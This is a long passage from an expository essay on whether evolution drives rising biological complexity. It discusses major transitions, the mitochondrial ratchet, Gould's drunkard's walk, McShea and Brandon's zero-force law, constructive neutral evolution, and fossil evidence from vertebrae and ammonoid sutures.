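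Heylighen (1996), in *The Growth of Structural and Functional Complexity during Evolution*, argued that variation and selection automatically produce more variety and more dependency among parts. This cannot be true of every lineage, because tapeworms became simpler as they evolved. Gains in complexity could still outnumber losses across all lineages, but only a count could establish that, and examples of parasites or mammals are not enough.

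The argument also doesn't establish how fast complexity grows. *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* suggests that accumulating gains would accelerate, but that happens only if having more parts makes further useful additions more frequent. If 20 of every 1,000 additions continue to be useful, the animal keeps gaining two kinds of parts per period, which is a constant rate.

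### The major transitions

In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) gave the best-known account of how selection built complex organisms. They suggested that a series of major transitions had made eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus, more complex than bacteria, and animals and plants more complex than single-celled eukaryotes. But they wrote that there was no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex with time, and no empirical evidence that they did. Their account therefore allows for most lineages staying as they were.

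Their original list had eight transitions: genes in compartments, chromosomes, the division of work between DNA and proteins, eukaryotic cells, sex, multicellular organisms, colonies with non-breeding castes, and human societies with language. Szathmáry's revision has seven:

| Origin of | What came together | What changed in inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Protocells | Naked genes, inside compartments | Cells passed on genes as a set |
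| Genetic code and bacterial cells | Molecular networks with different partial codes | Genes specified proteins through a code |
| Eukaryotic cells | A host cell and the ancestors of mitochondria | One cell carried cooperating genomes |
| Plastids | A eukaryotic cell and a photosynthetic bacterium | The cell gained a further genome |
| Multicellular plants, animals and fungi | Cells | Cells with the same DNA passed on different states |
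| Eusocial animal societies | Animals, in colonies with non-breeding castes | Signals and social learning |
| Societies with language | Large groups of people, mostly not kin | Language with complex syntax |

Szathmáry dropped sex as a separate transition because a mating pair neither becomes part of a larger organism nor produces new mating pairs. He added plastids, the structures in which plants photosynthesize, as a separate transition because cells acquired them much later than mitochondria.

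Corning and Szathmáry (2015) argue that a major reason independent organisms have joined together is synergy, meaning that partners achieve together what the same number could not achieve separately. Times Higher Education's *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes*, a review of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's 1995 book, repeats their illustration of two men in a boat. With one oar each they can row it forward, but one man with one oar goes in circles.

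*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) reports the criticism that the list mixes unlike events. The ancestors of mitochondria merged with another cell, whereas people who acquired language went on having children of their own. Other biologists have drawn up quite different lists. *Early evolution without a tree of life* (2011) compares the original eight events with Nick Lane's list, which includes sight and warm blood, and Eugene Koonin's, which includes viruses. Only the origin of eukaryotes is on all three. Szathmáry replies that the theory has always covered two subjects, inheritance and individuality, and that nobody claimed every transition had every feature. That is fair, but it doesn't help anyone extend the list into the future, because a series of unlike events has no obvious next member.

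Many biologists now count only mergers as major transitions. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* (2024) names four uncontroversial cases: the first cells, eukaryotic cells, multicellularity and eusocial colonies. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2015), West, Fisher and colleagues set two conditions for a transition. The members must have lost the ability to reproduce outside the group, and they must have so little conflict that the group behaves like one organism. Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants meet both conditions. Humans meet neither, so the stricter list, though more coherent, no longer ends with humans.

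### How a bacterium became a mitochondrion

Mitochondria release energy from food in nearly all eukaryotic cells, and they descend from free-living bacteria. Biologists still argue about the details, but the main steps were probably these:

1. An archaeon, a single-celled organism from a group separate from bacteria, took in a bacterium. It may or may not already have been able to engulf prey.
2. The bacterium multiplied inside the host, and the host passed it on when it divided. A bacterium that can spread only in this way does best when its host reproduces, so the two had largely the same interests.
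3. Copies of bacterial genes ended up in the host's own DNA. Once the host could make a protein from such a copy and deliver it to the bacterium, the bacterium could lose the original gene without harm.
4. The host gained control over when the bacterium divided.

Human mitochondria still have genes for 13 proteins, but they use more than a thousand others that the cell makes from genes in its nucleus. A mitochondrion outside the cell would lack nearly everything it needed to live alone. Selection could not easily restore its independence one gene at a time, because a single recovered gene would be redundant while the cell supplied the protein, and the mitochondrion would still need hundreds of others to live alone.

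Genes also move mainly one way, from mitochondria to the nucleus. A cell usually has many mitochondria, so if one breaks open, its DNA can reach the nucleus while the rest keep the cell alive. But a cell with only one nucleus generally dies if that nucleus breaks open.

The host can leave the partnership more easily than its mitochondria can. West and colleagues acknowledge that evolution can reverse mutual dependence, and they cite losses of mitochondria in parasites and repeated losses of plastids. Complete loss of mitochondria is very rare, though. Several parasites that seemed to lack them turned out to have shrunken relics called mitosomes, and *Living Organisms Author Their Read-Write Genomes in Evolution* (2017) states that the vast majority of eukaryotic lineages have either mitochondria or related structures. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues described an exception, *Monocercomonoides*,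 a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla. Its ancestors lost their mitochondria only after acquiring bacterial genes that replaced the one mitochondrial function they still needed.

Szathmáry reports an emerging consensus that mitochondria made complex cells possible by supplying more energy per gene. Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov disputed the energy calculations in 2017. The explanation for why mitochondria and their host cells can't easily separate does not depend on who is right.

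### How cells became bodies

Multicellularity arose more than 20 times, according to Szathmáry, but large and elaborate forms appeared only among plants, animals and fungi. West and colleagues divide the process into two steps, in which a cooperative group forms and then becomes an organism.

Cells can form groups because a clump is harder for a predator to eat, or because its members share the substances they secrete. How a group forms strongly affects how genetically similar its cells are. In slime molds, separate cells crawl together and may differ genetically. In the ancestors of animals and plants, daughter cells stayed attached after division, so every cell carried the same genes apart from new mutations.

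West and colleagues use a form of Hamilton's rule to explain the difference. A cell gains by helping if

r_h · B > r_o · C,

where B is the number of extra offspring its help produces, C is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and r_h and r_o are its relatedness to each. Let B be 3 and C be 2. In a clone both values of r are 1, so 3 exceeds 2 and helping pays. If the cell's relatedness to the offspring it helps is only 0.5, helping is worth 1.5 against a cost of 2, and a cell that looks after itself does better. In a clone, each cell "wants" whatever produces the most offspring for the whole group, so there is nothing to fight over. West and colleagues find that obligate multicellularity, in which cells cannot live any other way, evolved only where daughter cells stayed together.

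Cells in such a group can then specialize. Suppose two cells each have one unit of effort to divide between swimming and reproduction, and that effort x in either task returns x². If both cells split their effort equally, the pair gets 0.5 from each task. If one only swims and the other only reproduces, the pair gets 1 from each. With diminishing returns, such as √x, splitting would be better, at about 1.41 from each task. Some relatives of the green alga *Volvox* divide the work this way, with small cells that beat their flagella and large cells that reproduce.

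Eventually the specialists can no longer do each other's work. In higher termites, for example, queens cannot feed their young and workers cannot reproduce. West and colleagues admit that there is almost no research on why cells or insects lose abilities completely, so this step is the weakest part of the explanation.

Some multicellular lineages have returned to single cells. Baker's yeast descends from fungi that grew as multicellular threads, and Bettina Schirrmeister and colleagues inferred at least five such returns among cyanobacteria in a 2011 study. In these groups the cells were not very specialized, and many could still grow by themselves. Several lineages of sweat bees have similarly returned to solitary life from societies whose workers could still breed. As far as anyone knows, no free-living single-celled species descends from an animal with specialized tissues.

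The closest that body cells have come to living independently is a cancer that spreads between dogs during mating. Its cells descend from those of a dog that died thousands of years ago. Body cells, unlike mitochondria, keep nearly all their genes, which may be why these cells could outlive the dog they came from. But they can live only inside other dogs. The ratchet therefore seems weak when a group first forms and much stronger once its members depend on each other.

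### New niches and the order of the steps

Selection could also speed up the growth of complexity if, as Darwin suggested in his notebook, complex organisms made room for others. Yaeger (2009) traces a modern version of this idea to Conrad Waddington and Brian Arthur. In this version, niches become more complex as species multiply, and more complex organisms fill them. This would give a reason for useful additions to become more frequent as complexity grows, which Saunders and Ho's argument lacks.

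But complex organisms also make room for simple ones. Every bird hosts lice, worms and an enormous number of bacteria. Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, points out that a major transition adds a new level of organization that coexists with the simpler ones. The abundance of bacteria is therefore consistent with the theory of major transitions, but it counts against the view that selection pushes all life toward greater complexity, since bacteria have had as long as any other organisms to become complex.

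Knoll and Bambach (2000), in *Directionality in the History of Life*, combine a spread in all directions with real steps upward. They divide the history of life into six "megatrajectories":

1. From the origin of life to the last common ancestor of everything now living.
2. The spread of bacteria and archaea into many ways of making a living chemically.
3. Eukaryotic cells.
4. Multicellular life.
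5. The invasion of the land.
6. Technological intelligence.

Within each megatrajectory, organisms spread out between a left wall, the least complexity that life of that kind can have, and a right wall, the most it can have. A new megatrajectory begins when a lineage gets over the right wall by obtaining resources in a fundamentally new way. The six megatrajectories have steadily enlarged what Knoll and Bambach call ecospace, the range of ways organisms use their surroundings.

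They argue that the order follows from the logic of ecosystems, because each level must exist before the next can evolve. This is convincing for the third step, since a eukaryotic cell contains a former bacterium. The argument also explains why the sequence looks like a staircase. But a level can be necessary for the next without causing it, so the next may never evolve.

### Whether another level will follow

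If no multicellular lineage ever became single-celled again, the ratchet at that level would be perfect, but the chance that multicellular organisms would go on to form colonies like those of ants could still be 90 percent or one in a billion. Contingent irreversibility affects only the rate at which lineages return to a simpler level, which is separate from the rate at which they reach a more complex one.

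There is good evidence that the second is often low. West and colleagues argue that a larger benefit from cooperation cannot make up for low relatedness, so they don't expect a major transition in slime molds, or in birds that breed cooperatively but mate with several partners. Szathmáry lists "limited" transitions that have not developed fully, such as lichens, in which fungi and algae live as one body. He thinks some of them may still do so in the billions of years to come. Some steps have happened more than once. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bacterium about 60 million years ago, independently of plants. But Szathmáry finds it puzzling that no cell is known to have acquired a second kind of mitochondrion.

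The systems theorist John Stewart is more confident that another level will come. In *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, Stewart (2019) agrees that selection does not favor complexity for its own sake, but argues that there is a trend toward integration, from molecules to cells to bodies to animal societies, and then from human bands to tribes, kingdoms and nation states. He accepts Karl Popper's warning against extrapolating a trend without knowing its cause and whether that cause will continue.

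Stewart's proposed cause is "management", meaning any process within a group that can reward members who cooperate and restrain those who take without giving. Examples include governments that punish theft and inherited tendencies that lead insects to punish nestmates. Management makes cooperation benefit each member, and groups that cooperate can outcompete those that don't. He reasons that cooperation among the largest existing units would always bring some further benefit, so the process should repeat. He expects the next step to be a single planet-wide organization, and later ones to reach the scale of galaxies.

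Stewart also answers the objection about bacteria by saying that many live between soil particles, where a larger managed body would not fit. His answer is sensible, but it means conceding that some niches favor staying small. He adds that humans are now drawing bacteria into a global organization, but this reply relies on the prediction he is trying to defend.

The biological evidence doesn't fit Stewart's mechanism very well. West and colleagues conclude that suppressing cheats played only a limited part in the transitions to multicellularity and insect societies, because clones and the offspring of lifelong monogamous pairs had little conflict to suppress. Honeybees, whose workers destroy one another's eggs, are an exception. Stewart says that management is easy to overlook when it is spread among a group's members, which may be true but also makes his theory harder to test.

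The human part of the sequence also involves a different kind of process. Citizens can emigrate and have children elsewhere, and a conquered kingdom can regain its independence, but the mitochondria in a eukaryotic cell can do nothing comparable. Stewart's *Towards a general theory of the major cooperative evolutionary transitions* (2020) nevertheless again uses both modern societies and eukaryotic cells as key examples.

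Stewart himself raises the most serious objection to extrapolating from earlier transitions. He holds that they succeeded because many groups competed and the better organized ones survived. Earth can have only one global organization at a time, so it will have no rivals to outcompete. He concludes that selection on Earth will not drive the next step and that people must take it deliberately, if at all. People could adopt or reject the planetary organization he proposes, and the history of cells and insects is no basis for estimating how likely they are to adopt it.

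## The view that complexity rises without being favored

Complexity can rise even if having more parts brings no advantage. Gould argued that life began near the least complexity possible, so it had room to spread only toward greater complexity. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that an organism's parts gradually become different from one another unless something keeps them alike. Some molecular biologists argue that cells come to depend on parts they didn't need at first and then can't get rid of them.

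### Gould's lower limit

John Maynard Smith stated the simplest version of this view in 1970. The first organisms must have been very simple, so any large change in complexity had to be an increase. He called this an "obvious and uninteresting explanation", but Stephen Jay Gould later built much of *Full House* (1996) on it.

Gould compared evolution to a drunkard staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. Each step is as likely to take him toward the wall as away from it, but he can't pass through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter even though he wasn't heading there. For life, the wall is the least complexity that a living thing can have, and bacteria are right beside it. *Progress vs. Variation Part II*, a blog post by prof-pangaea, reproduces passages in which Gould points out that bacteria were the only life for more than half of life's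 history. Their level of complexity has always been the most common, so he doubts that progress can be the main thrust of evolution.

Suppose a lineage starts at the wall and its complexity goes up or down by one at each step with equal probability, except that at the wall it can only go up. After n steps, the lineage's average distance from the wall is about √(2n/π), or 0.8√n.

| Steps | Average distance | Commonest distance | Lineages within 10 steps of the wall |
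|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 2 | 73% |
| 2,500 | 40 | 2 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 2 | 9% |

The average rises without any bias toward complexity, while the most common position stays next to the wall. But the average rises more and more slowly. It takes 100 steps to reach 8, another 300 to reach 16, and another 1,200 to reach 32.

The last column is a problem for Gould's argument. After 10,000 steps, the most common position is still near the wall, but more than nine in ten lineages have moved well away from it. Real bacteria, however, vastly outnumber all other organisms. Random spreading can't be the whole reason for that, and selection for small, fast-dividing cells probably explains much of the rest.

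If lineages also multiply, the maximum rises faster than the average. If the number of lineages grows by 0.1 percent per step, one lineage becomes about 22,000 after 10,000 steps. The average distance from the wall is still about 80, but the most complex lineage is roughly 400 steps away, because with more lineages there is a greater chance that one will have a long run of upward steps. The maximum eventually rises at a nearly constant rate of about √(2g) per step, where g is the growth rate of the number of lineages. Once that number levels off, the maximum rises more slowly. Gould's account can explain a steadily rising maximum, but not an accelerating one unless g increases.

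Gould applied the same reasoning to body size. Cope's rule holds that most lineages grow larger over time. According to *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, a critical essay from the Institute for the Study of Complex Systems, Gould dismissed the trend as an artefact of life having started small. He also held, according to the essay, that natural selection doesn't produce complexity and that organisms merely wander into it.

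The model allows selection to determine every step, with one lineage gaining a gut because it helps and another losing its gut because it no longer does. The walk is random only in the sense that gains and losses are equally common in total across all lineages. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, accepts that evolution has an "arrow of complexity" and argues that a passive trend is the most reasonable interpretation of it. Whether gains and losses are equally common has to be checked against the fossil record.

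### The zero-force evolutionary law

McShea and Brandon begin *Biology's First Law* (2010) with the example of a picket fence. When the fence is new, all the pickets are white and identical. A few years later, one has lost its paint, another has cracked, and moss is growing on a third. The pickets have become more varied because each one weathers separately.

They propose that the same thing happens in living systems. Their zero-force evolutionary law holds that, in any system with variation and heredity, diversity and complexity will increase on average if no selection, other force or constraint acts on them. In its general form, the law describes a tendency that is always present, though selection and constraints can strengthen or cancel it. *Towards a Research Programme Aiming at Causes and Consequences of Reticulate Evolution* (2025) notes that the law applies at every level of organization,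 including the parts of a cell and the species in a group.

McShea and Brandon measure complexity either by the number of part types or by how much the parts differ. The second measure makes the law plausible. Suppose an insect has two identical bristles, and in every generation each is equally likely to grow or shrink by one unit, independently of the other. After one generation, there is a 50 percent chance that the bristles differ by two units. After t generations, the average difference is about 1.13√t, although the expected length of each bristle hasn't changed. After 100 generations, the average difference is about 11 units, and the chance that the bristles are the same length is only about 6 percent. If a single gene set both lengths, the bristles would change together and remain identical, so the result depends on the parts varying independently.

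For parts with many features, the law describes a driven trend. With only one feature, the process looks like the walk away from a wall again, with the wall at zero difference. Once the bristles differ by 10 units, their difference is as likely to shrink as to grow in the next generation. But real parts have more than one feature. Suppose that the bristles also vary in thickness in the same way, that they now differ by 10 units in both respects, and that we measure the overall difference as a straight-line distance. That distance then increases in 7 cases out of 16, decreases in 5 and stays the same in 4. The bias becomes stronger with more features, because there are many more ways for two things to become different than to become alike.

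Critics have objected to calling this a law, partly because its conditions hardly ever hold. *Investigating the evolution and development of biological complexity* points out that McShea and Brandon themselves acknowledge that organisms are seldom, if ever, free of constraints and selection. They compare the law to Newton's law of inertia, which also describes a situation that never occurs in pure form. The comparison is only partly fair, because physicists can calculate how far a given force will push a body off its straight line, while the zero-force law doesn't specify how fast parts should diverge or how much selection would be needed to stop them. As a result, a rise in complexity can be attributed to the law and a fall to selection.

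Martin Barrett, Elliott Sober and colleagues made a different objection in *Puzzles for ZFEL* (2012), arguing that with no evolutionary causes at work, diversity and complexity would not change. McShea and Brandon treat mutation as part of the background and selection as a force, but someone else could classify them differently. In a finite population without new mutations, for example, chance alone eliminates variants until only one remains, so diversity falls.

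The law has some experimental support. In 2013, Leonore Fleming and McShea compared laboratory mutants of the fruit fly with normal flies, reasoning that selection is much weaker in a laboratory than in the wild. The mutants were significantly more complex, especially in parts under weak constraint. This is useful evidence that mutation tends to make parts differ, although the sample may be biased because geneticists are more likely to notice and keep flies that look odd.

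The fly result also shows why many people object to counting differences as complexity. A fly with one deformed wing scores higher than a fly with two good ones, just as the fence scored higher as it fell apart. McShea and Brandon accept this, and use the term "pure complexity" for a measure that ignores function. But that measure may not capture what people want explained when they ask how a microbe's descendants came to include elephants.

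Parts can also differ without being different kinds of part. Two bristles that are 1,000 and 1,011 units long would still count as one kind. The law supports a rise in the number of kinds only if small differences eventually add up to new kinds, and selection may prevent that by removing flies whose bristles no longer work. McShea and Brandon would reply that if parts tend to diverge by themselves, biologists should be explaining why organisms have remained so simple, rather than why they became complex.

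### How a spare part becomes necessary

The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus named constructive neutral evolution in 1999, generalizing an idea that Patrick Covello and Michael Gray had published in 1993. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, explain it with a clock. A central gear, powered by a battery, turns the hands. Someone adds another gear with its own power source, which makes no difference to how the clock runs. When the central gear later loses its power, the clock keeps running because the new gear drives the central one, but removing the new gear would now stop the clock.

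In a cell, the process goes like this:

1. A part or an interaction appears that the cell doesn't need. It might be a second copy of a gene, or a protein that happens to stick to another one. Stoltzfus calls this an excess capacity.
2. Because of it, a mutation that would have been harmful becomes harmless. If a cell has two copies of a gene, damage to one of them may not matter.
3. Such a mutation spreads through the population by chance, a process called random genetic drift.
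4. The cell now needs the extra part. Selection eliminates any descendant that loses it.

Selection acts in the last step, but only to prevent losses. The cell with more parts never leaves more offspring than the cell with fewer.

Neutral mutations can accumulate even though each one is unlikely to spread. In a population of a million single-celled organisms, a new neutral mutation has a one-in-a-million chance of taking over, but a million organisms are producing such mutations. These effects cancel, so neutral changes accumulate at the rate they arise in a single organism, whatever the population size. Slightly harmful mutations behave almost like neutral ones in small populations, but selection removes them efficiently in large ones. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues therefore expect more needless complexity in animals and plants than in bacteria, which tend to have larger populations, and they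 point out that bacterial ribosomes, which build proteins, are often streamlined.

The process has a direction because mutations damage a protein more often than they repair it. Suppose that, at one site in a protein, damaging mutations are 50 times as common as repairing ones. While another protein compensates for the damage, neither kind affects fitness, so in the long run the site will be intact only 1/51 of the time, or about 2 percent. If the protein needs three such sites intact to work by itself, it will be able to do so only about 1/130,000 of the time. Any single step could be reversed, but the protein becomes very unlikely to regain its independence as damage accumulates. Mitochondria may have lost many of their genes to their hosts in the same way.

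Some features of cells are hard to explain in any other way. Kinetoplastids, single-celled organisms that include the parasite behind sleeping sickness, have mitochondrial genes that are unusable without editing. Elaborate machinery must insert and delete letters in the RNA copies before the cell can use them, and the resulting proteins are unremarkable. If this machinery already existed for some other reason, the faults in the genes would have been harmless when they arose. The alternative explanation, that the machinery evolved to correct existing faults, requires the organisms to have survived with faulty genes until it did.

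### The proton pump of fungi

Stories of this kind are easy to invent, so experiments on ancestral proteins are valuable. *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues, 2012) examines a pump that keeps certain compartments of the cell acidic by moving protons across membranes. The pump has a rotating ring of proteins. In animals and most other organisms with a cell nucleus, the ring contains two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. In fungi it also contains a third kind, Vma11, and the pump fails if any of the three is missing.

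Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that was duplicated at least 800 million years ago. Finnigan and colleagues compared 139 present-day proteins of the family, calculated the most probable sequence of the protein from before the duplication, and synthesized its gene. They then put the gene into yeast that lacked parts of the ring. Yeast can't grow on a medium high in calcium chloride without a working pump, so growth on this medium showed whether the old protein could replace the missing proteins.

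The ancestral protein from before the duplication could replace either Vma3 or Vma11. It could also partly make up for the loss of both, and together with a reconstructed ancestral Vma16 it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern proteins. A ring with two kinds of parts could thus do the job of the modern ring with three. The ancestors of Vma3 and Vma11 from just after the duplication could each replace only their own descendant.

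To find out what had been lost, Finnigan and colleagues fused the ancestral proteins to Vma16, which fixed their positions in the ring. The protein from before the duplication worked on either side of Vma16. One of its two descendants worked only on one side, and the other only on the opposite side. Each had lost some of the surfaces that attached the original protein to its neighbors, so the ring could no longer close without both.

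The two lineages had accumulated 25 and 31 amino acid changes, but a single change from one lineage was enough to abolish the old protein's ability to act as Vma3, and a single change from the other greatly reduced its ability to act as Vma11. In UChicago News' *Scientists use ‘molecular time travel’ to recreate evolution of complexity* (2012), Joseph Thornton, one of the researchers, describes such molecular machines as "cobbled together during evolution by tinkering, degradation, and good luck".

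The experiment is strong evidence that losses alone could have made the third part necessary, but weaker evidence that the third part never brought any benefit. Finnigan and colleagues acknowledge that specialization might have raised fitness, though they found no sign of a new function. The change that stopped the old protein from acting as Vma3 also made it better at acting as Vma11, which we would expect if specialization had some advantage. A growth test on a plate could also easily miss an advantage of a tenth of a percent, which would matter to selection in a large yeast population.

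*Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication*, a later paper, identifies at least eight other duplications, independent of the one in fungi, after which the two copies diverged in a similar way. This fits the claim that such increases in complexity are easy. But biologists also often take repeated evolution of the same feature as a sign of selection, so the finding fits either explanation.

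### The hydrophobic ratchet

Most proteins work in complexes of two or more. Biologists usually assume a complex does something a single protein couldn't, but for many complexes nobody has found such a function. Hochberg, Liu and colleagues proposed in *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes* (2020) that proteins can become unable to leave a complex even when it is useless.

Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Molecular time travel* (2020) explains the mechanism. The inside of a cell is watery, and a protein with too many hydrophobic (water-repelling) amino acids on its surface folds badly, so selection removes mutations that add them. But when two proteins stick together, the surfaces where they meet are hidden from the water, and the same mutations do no harm there. Mutation produces hydrophobic amino acids more often than an exposed surface can tolerate,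 so they build up where the proteins meet until neither protein can function alone.

Hochberg and colleagues tested this on steroid hormone receptors, proteins that switch genes on when a hormone such as estrogen binds to them. They reconstructed an ancient receptor that formed pairs, and pairing contributed nothing to its function that they could detect. But exposing the hydrophobic surface between the partners to water made the protein less stable and caused it to clump. Selection would therefore have preserved the pairing for hundreds of millions of years only because separation was harmful.

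One branch of the family did stop forming pairs. Its ancestral receptor worked singly but had acquired an extra tail that covered the hydrophobic patch. When Hochberg and colleagues removed the tail, the receptor did not resume forming pairs. The lineage had stopped depending on pairing but had come to depend on the tail, which suggests that the ratchet can fail without the protein returning to its original state.

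They then examined a database of hundreds of families of protein complexes and found signs of the same entrenchment in most. In UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity*, Hochberg suggests that our cells have probably accumulated a massive stock of such complexes, many of which never did anything useful. That claim goes well beyond the experiment, which concerned one family. A hydrophobic surface shows that a complex would be hard to lose, not that it is useless, because useful complexes would become entrenched too.

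*An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes*, a 2023 study of complexes made from copies of the same protein, supports a moderate version of the claim, in which mutation and selection have both shaped the surfaces where the copies meet. It concludes that forming a complex is unlikely to help the biochemical function of a significant fraction of these proteins. But the amino acids at those surfaces evolve in step with one another, probably because selection favors proteins that assemble correctly.

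### How far the neutral ratchet reaches

Not every complex arose this way. Hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood of vertebrates, consists of four proteins. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues cite a reconstruction of its evolution in which the step from one protein to two may have been neutral, but the step from two to four immediately improved how it handles oxygen. Neutral steps can also provide material for later adaptation. The first ribosomes may have consisted only of RNA. Proteins may have joined them as structural supports and later, under selection, helped make them more efficient.

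Researchers can also test for available neutral routes without reconstructing the past. Després, Dubé and colleagues (2024), in *Compensatory mutations potentiate constructive neutral evolution by gene duplication*, duplicated the gene for a yeast enzyme that works as a pair of identical proteins, and let the copies evolve. Mutations in the two copies can compensate for each other, so a mixed pair works although neither protein works with a copy of itself. The cell then needs both genes. Their results imply at least 207 such mixed pairs, so there seem to be many ways for a cell to go from needing one gene to needing two.

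Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues concede that most proposed examples are speculative. Often the only evidence is that a related organism manages with something simpler. The theory was also still almost entirely verbal when they wrote, with no general equations to predict how much complexity should arise.

It is also unclear how much this theory explains about the complexity of bodies. Fungi have a proton pump with more kinds of parts than the animal version, but animals have far more kinds of cells, and baker's yeast, a fungus, is a single cell. Some biologists have extended the theory to whole cells and to communities of microbes that depend on each other for nutrients, but the experiments so far concern proteins. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026) describes the causes of rising complexity as highly debated and suggests that different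 processes may operate at different scales.

### A trend without a ratchet, and a ratchet without progress

If Gould is right, maximum complexity can rise without a ratchet, so its rise isn't evidence for premise 3. On McShea and Brandon's account, an organism's parts are more likely to become different than alike. But nothing in the organism has to depend on those differences, so selection for matching parts can erase them without breaking anything. Constructive neutral evolution does make parts depend on each other, so it supports premise 3, at least for the molecular parts of cells.

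None of these accounts gives much support to premise 4. The average in Gould's walk and the difference between two drifting parts both grow with the square root of time, so their growth slows. Constructive neutral evolution might speed up, since each new gene can itself be duplicated, but without a quantitative theory nobody can say whether it does.

The neutral ratchet also gives no reason to expect greater complexity to bring greater abilities. Fungi have needed a third kind of protein in their proton pump for about 800 million years, but Finnigan and colleagues found nothing that the pump does with three kinds that it didn't do with two.

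## What fossils show about complexity and its pace

If selection adds parts more readily than it removes them, most lineages should gain parts over time. In Gould's random walk, a lineage well above the lower limit loses parts as often as it gains them. Fossils can in principle show which happened, and in 1994 McShea set out tests to distinguish the two.

### McShea's tests

In the simplest test, described earlier, a rising minimum level of complexity points to a driven trend, while a steady minimum fits either kind. The test can't tell the two apart for life as a whole, because bacteria have kept the minimum steady.

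Comparing ancestors with their descendants is more powerful. About half the changes should be increases in a passive trend, and more than half in a driven trend. With 100 pairs, chance would produce 60 or more increases only about 3 percent of the time, so a good sample can reveal even a moderate bias. *Evolutionary Trends* (2008) warns against starting from an ancestor near the minimum complexity, since its descendants will very likely be more complex under either kind of trend. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* (2020) follows McShea's advice to count only cases where ancestor and descendant are both above average. It concludes that the trend in these bacteria was driven, but it measured patterns in DNA sequences, not kinds of parts.

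McShea's third test doesn't require known ancestors. In a passive trend, the distribution of complexity is skewed, with most species near the lower limit and a long tail of a few complex ones. The members of a subgroup descended from a single species far out in that tail never reach the limit, so they should spread about equally toward greater and lesser complexity. If the subgroup also has a long tail toward greater complexity, a bias in that direction probably operates throughout the whole group, and the trend is probably driven.

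Whether a trend appears passive or driven can depend on scale. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates a case in which every subgroup spreads passively, yet the minimum for the whole group rises. The tests also don't identify causes. A driven trend might come from selection, but under McShea and Brandon's zero-force law, one would arise even without selection.

### Backbones

McShea applied the tests to vertebral columns. He scored each column by how much its vertebrae differ from one another, after correcting for the animal's size. Fish vertebrae are much alike and mammal vertebrae differ a great deal, so the maximum score, and almost certainly the mean, has risen since vertebrates first appeared. The minimum has stayed at about the level of fish.

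To find out whether the rise was driven, McShea compared ancestors with descendants in five groups of mammals: squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins. Discover's *Onward and Upward?* reports that the ancestors and descendants were about 30 million years apart and that he measured six dimensions of each vertebra. Most comparisons showed no significant change. Where complexity did change, it was as likely to fall as to rise, according to The University Record's *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says*. McShea concluded that the trend was passive.

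Later work on the same structure disagrees. Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019), in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, studied synapsids, the group that includes mammals and their extinct relatives. They compared several models of how complexity x might change. In a pure random walk, each change is independent of x. In the model that fitted best, x is also pulled toward a preferred level θ:

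change in x = α(θ − x) + random variation,

where α is the strength of the pull and θ differs between parts of the family tree. The data rejected the random walk even after Jones and colleagues allowed for the scarcity of complete fossil backbones. A model in which early synapsids were held near one level and later ones wandered freely did better, but still worse than the model with several preferred levels.

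*Mammal backbones shine a light on the evolution of complexity*, the researchers' own account of the work, also describes distinct steps at several points in the evolutionary tree and rejects a long, steady climb. The Stephanie Pierce Lab at Harvard places the major increases in complexity in cynodonts, the group from which mammals descend, and in the northern placental mammals, and links both to greater aerobic capacity.

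All five of McShea's groups are northern placentals. If the second leap came early in northern placental history, his comparisons began after both leaps, and he would have found no trend even if the leaps produced nearly all of the rise. McShea also counts rare upward jumps between groups as a driven trend at the largest scale, whereas Jones and colleagues reserve "driven" for a sustained push. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from which animals the two studies compared and how they defined "driven", though "passive" still seems the wrong word for synapsids as a whole.

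*Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (2023) covers 1,136 living species. It scores a backbone by how many vertebrae lie in each region, such as the neck and chest, and how evenly they are divided among the regions. It finds changes that are "both directional and sustained", and a tendency for lineages that already score high to gain more. An acceleration would need that sort of feedback. But the study estimates ancestors' scores from living species, and such estimates are least reliable when there is a trend.

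### Ammonoids and arthropods

Ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, lived in coiled shells divided into chambers. The line where a chamber wall met the outer shell is called a suture. Sutures are gently wavy in early species and have curves within curves in many later ones. In 1999, Saunders, Work and Nikolaeva measured the sutures of 588 Paleozoic genera and found that mean complexity had risen by 1,600 percent in 140 million years, or a doubling about every 34 million years. In 475 ancestor-descendant pairs, the descendant was more than twice as likely to be more complex as to be less complex. Mean complexity also rose by an average of 34 percent within twelve subgroups.

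This is about as clear as evidence for a driven trend gets. The bias raised complexity between mass extinctions, but the extinctions tended to remove the more complex forms, so complexity had to climb again from a lower level each time.

*Evolution of biological complexity* also covers ammonoid sutures but reaches the opposite conclusion. Descendants showed no tendency to become more or less complex, and complex genera were no more likely than simple ones to die out. Average complexity rose from the Devonian to the Triassic and then stayed level or fell slightly, while simple sutures kept appearing.

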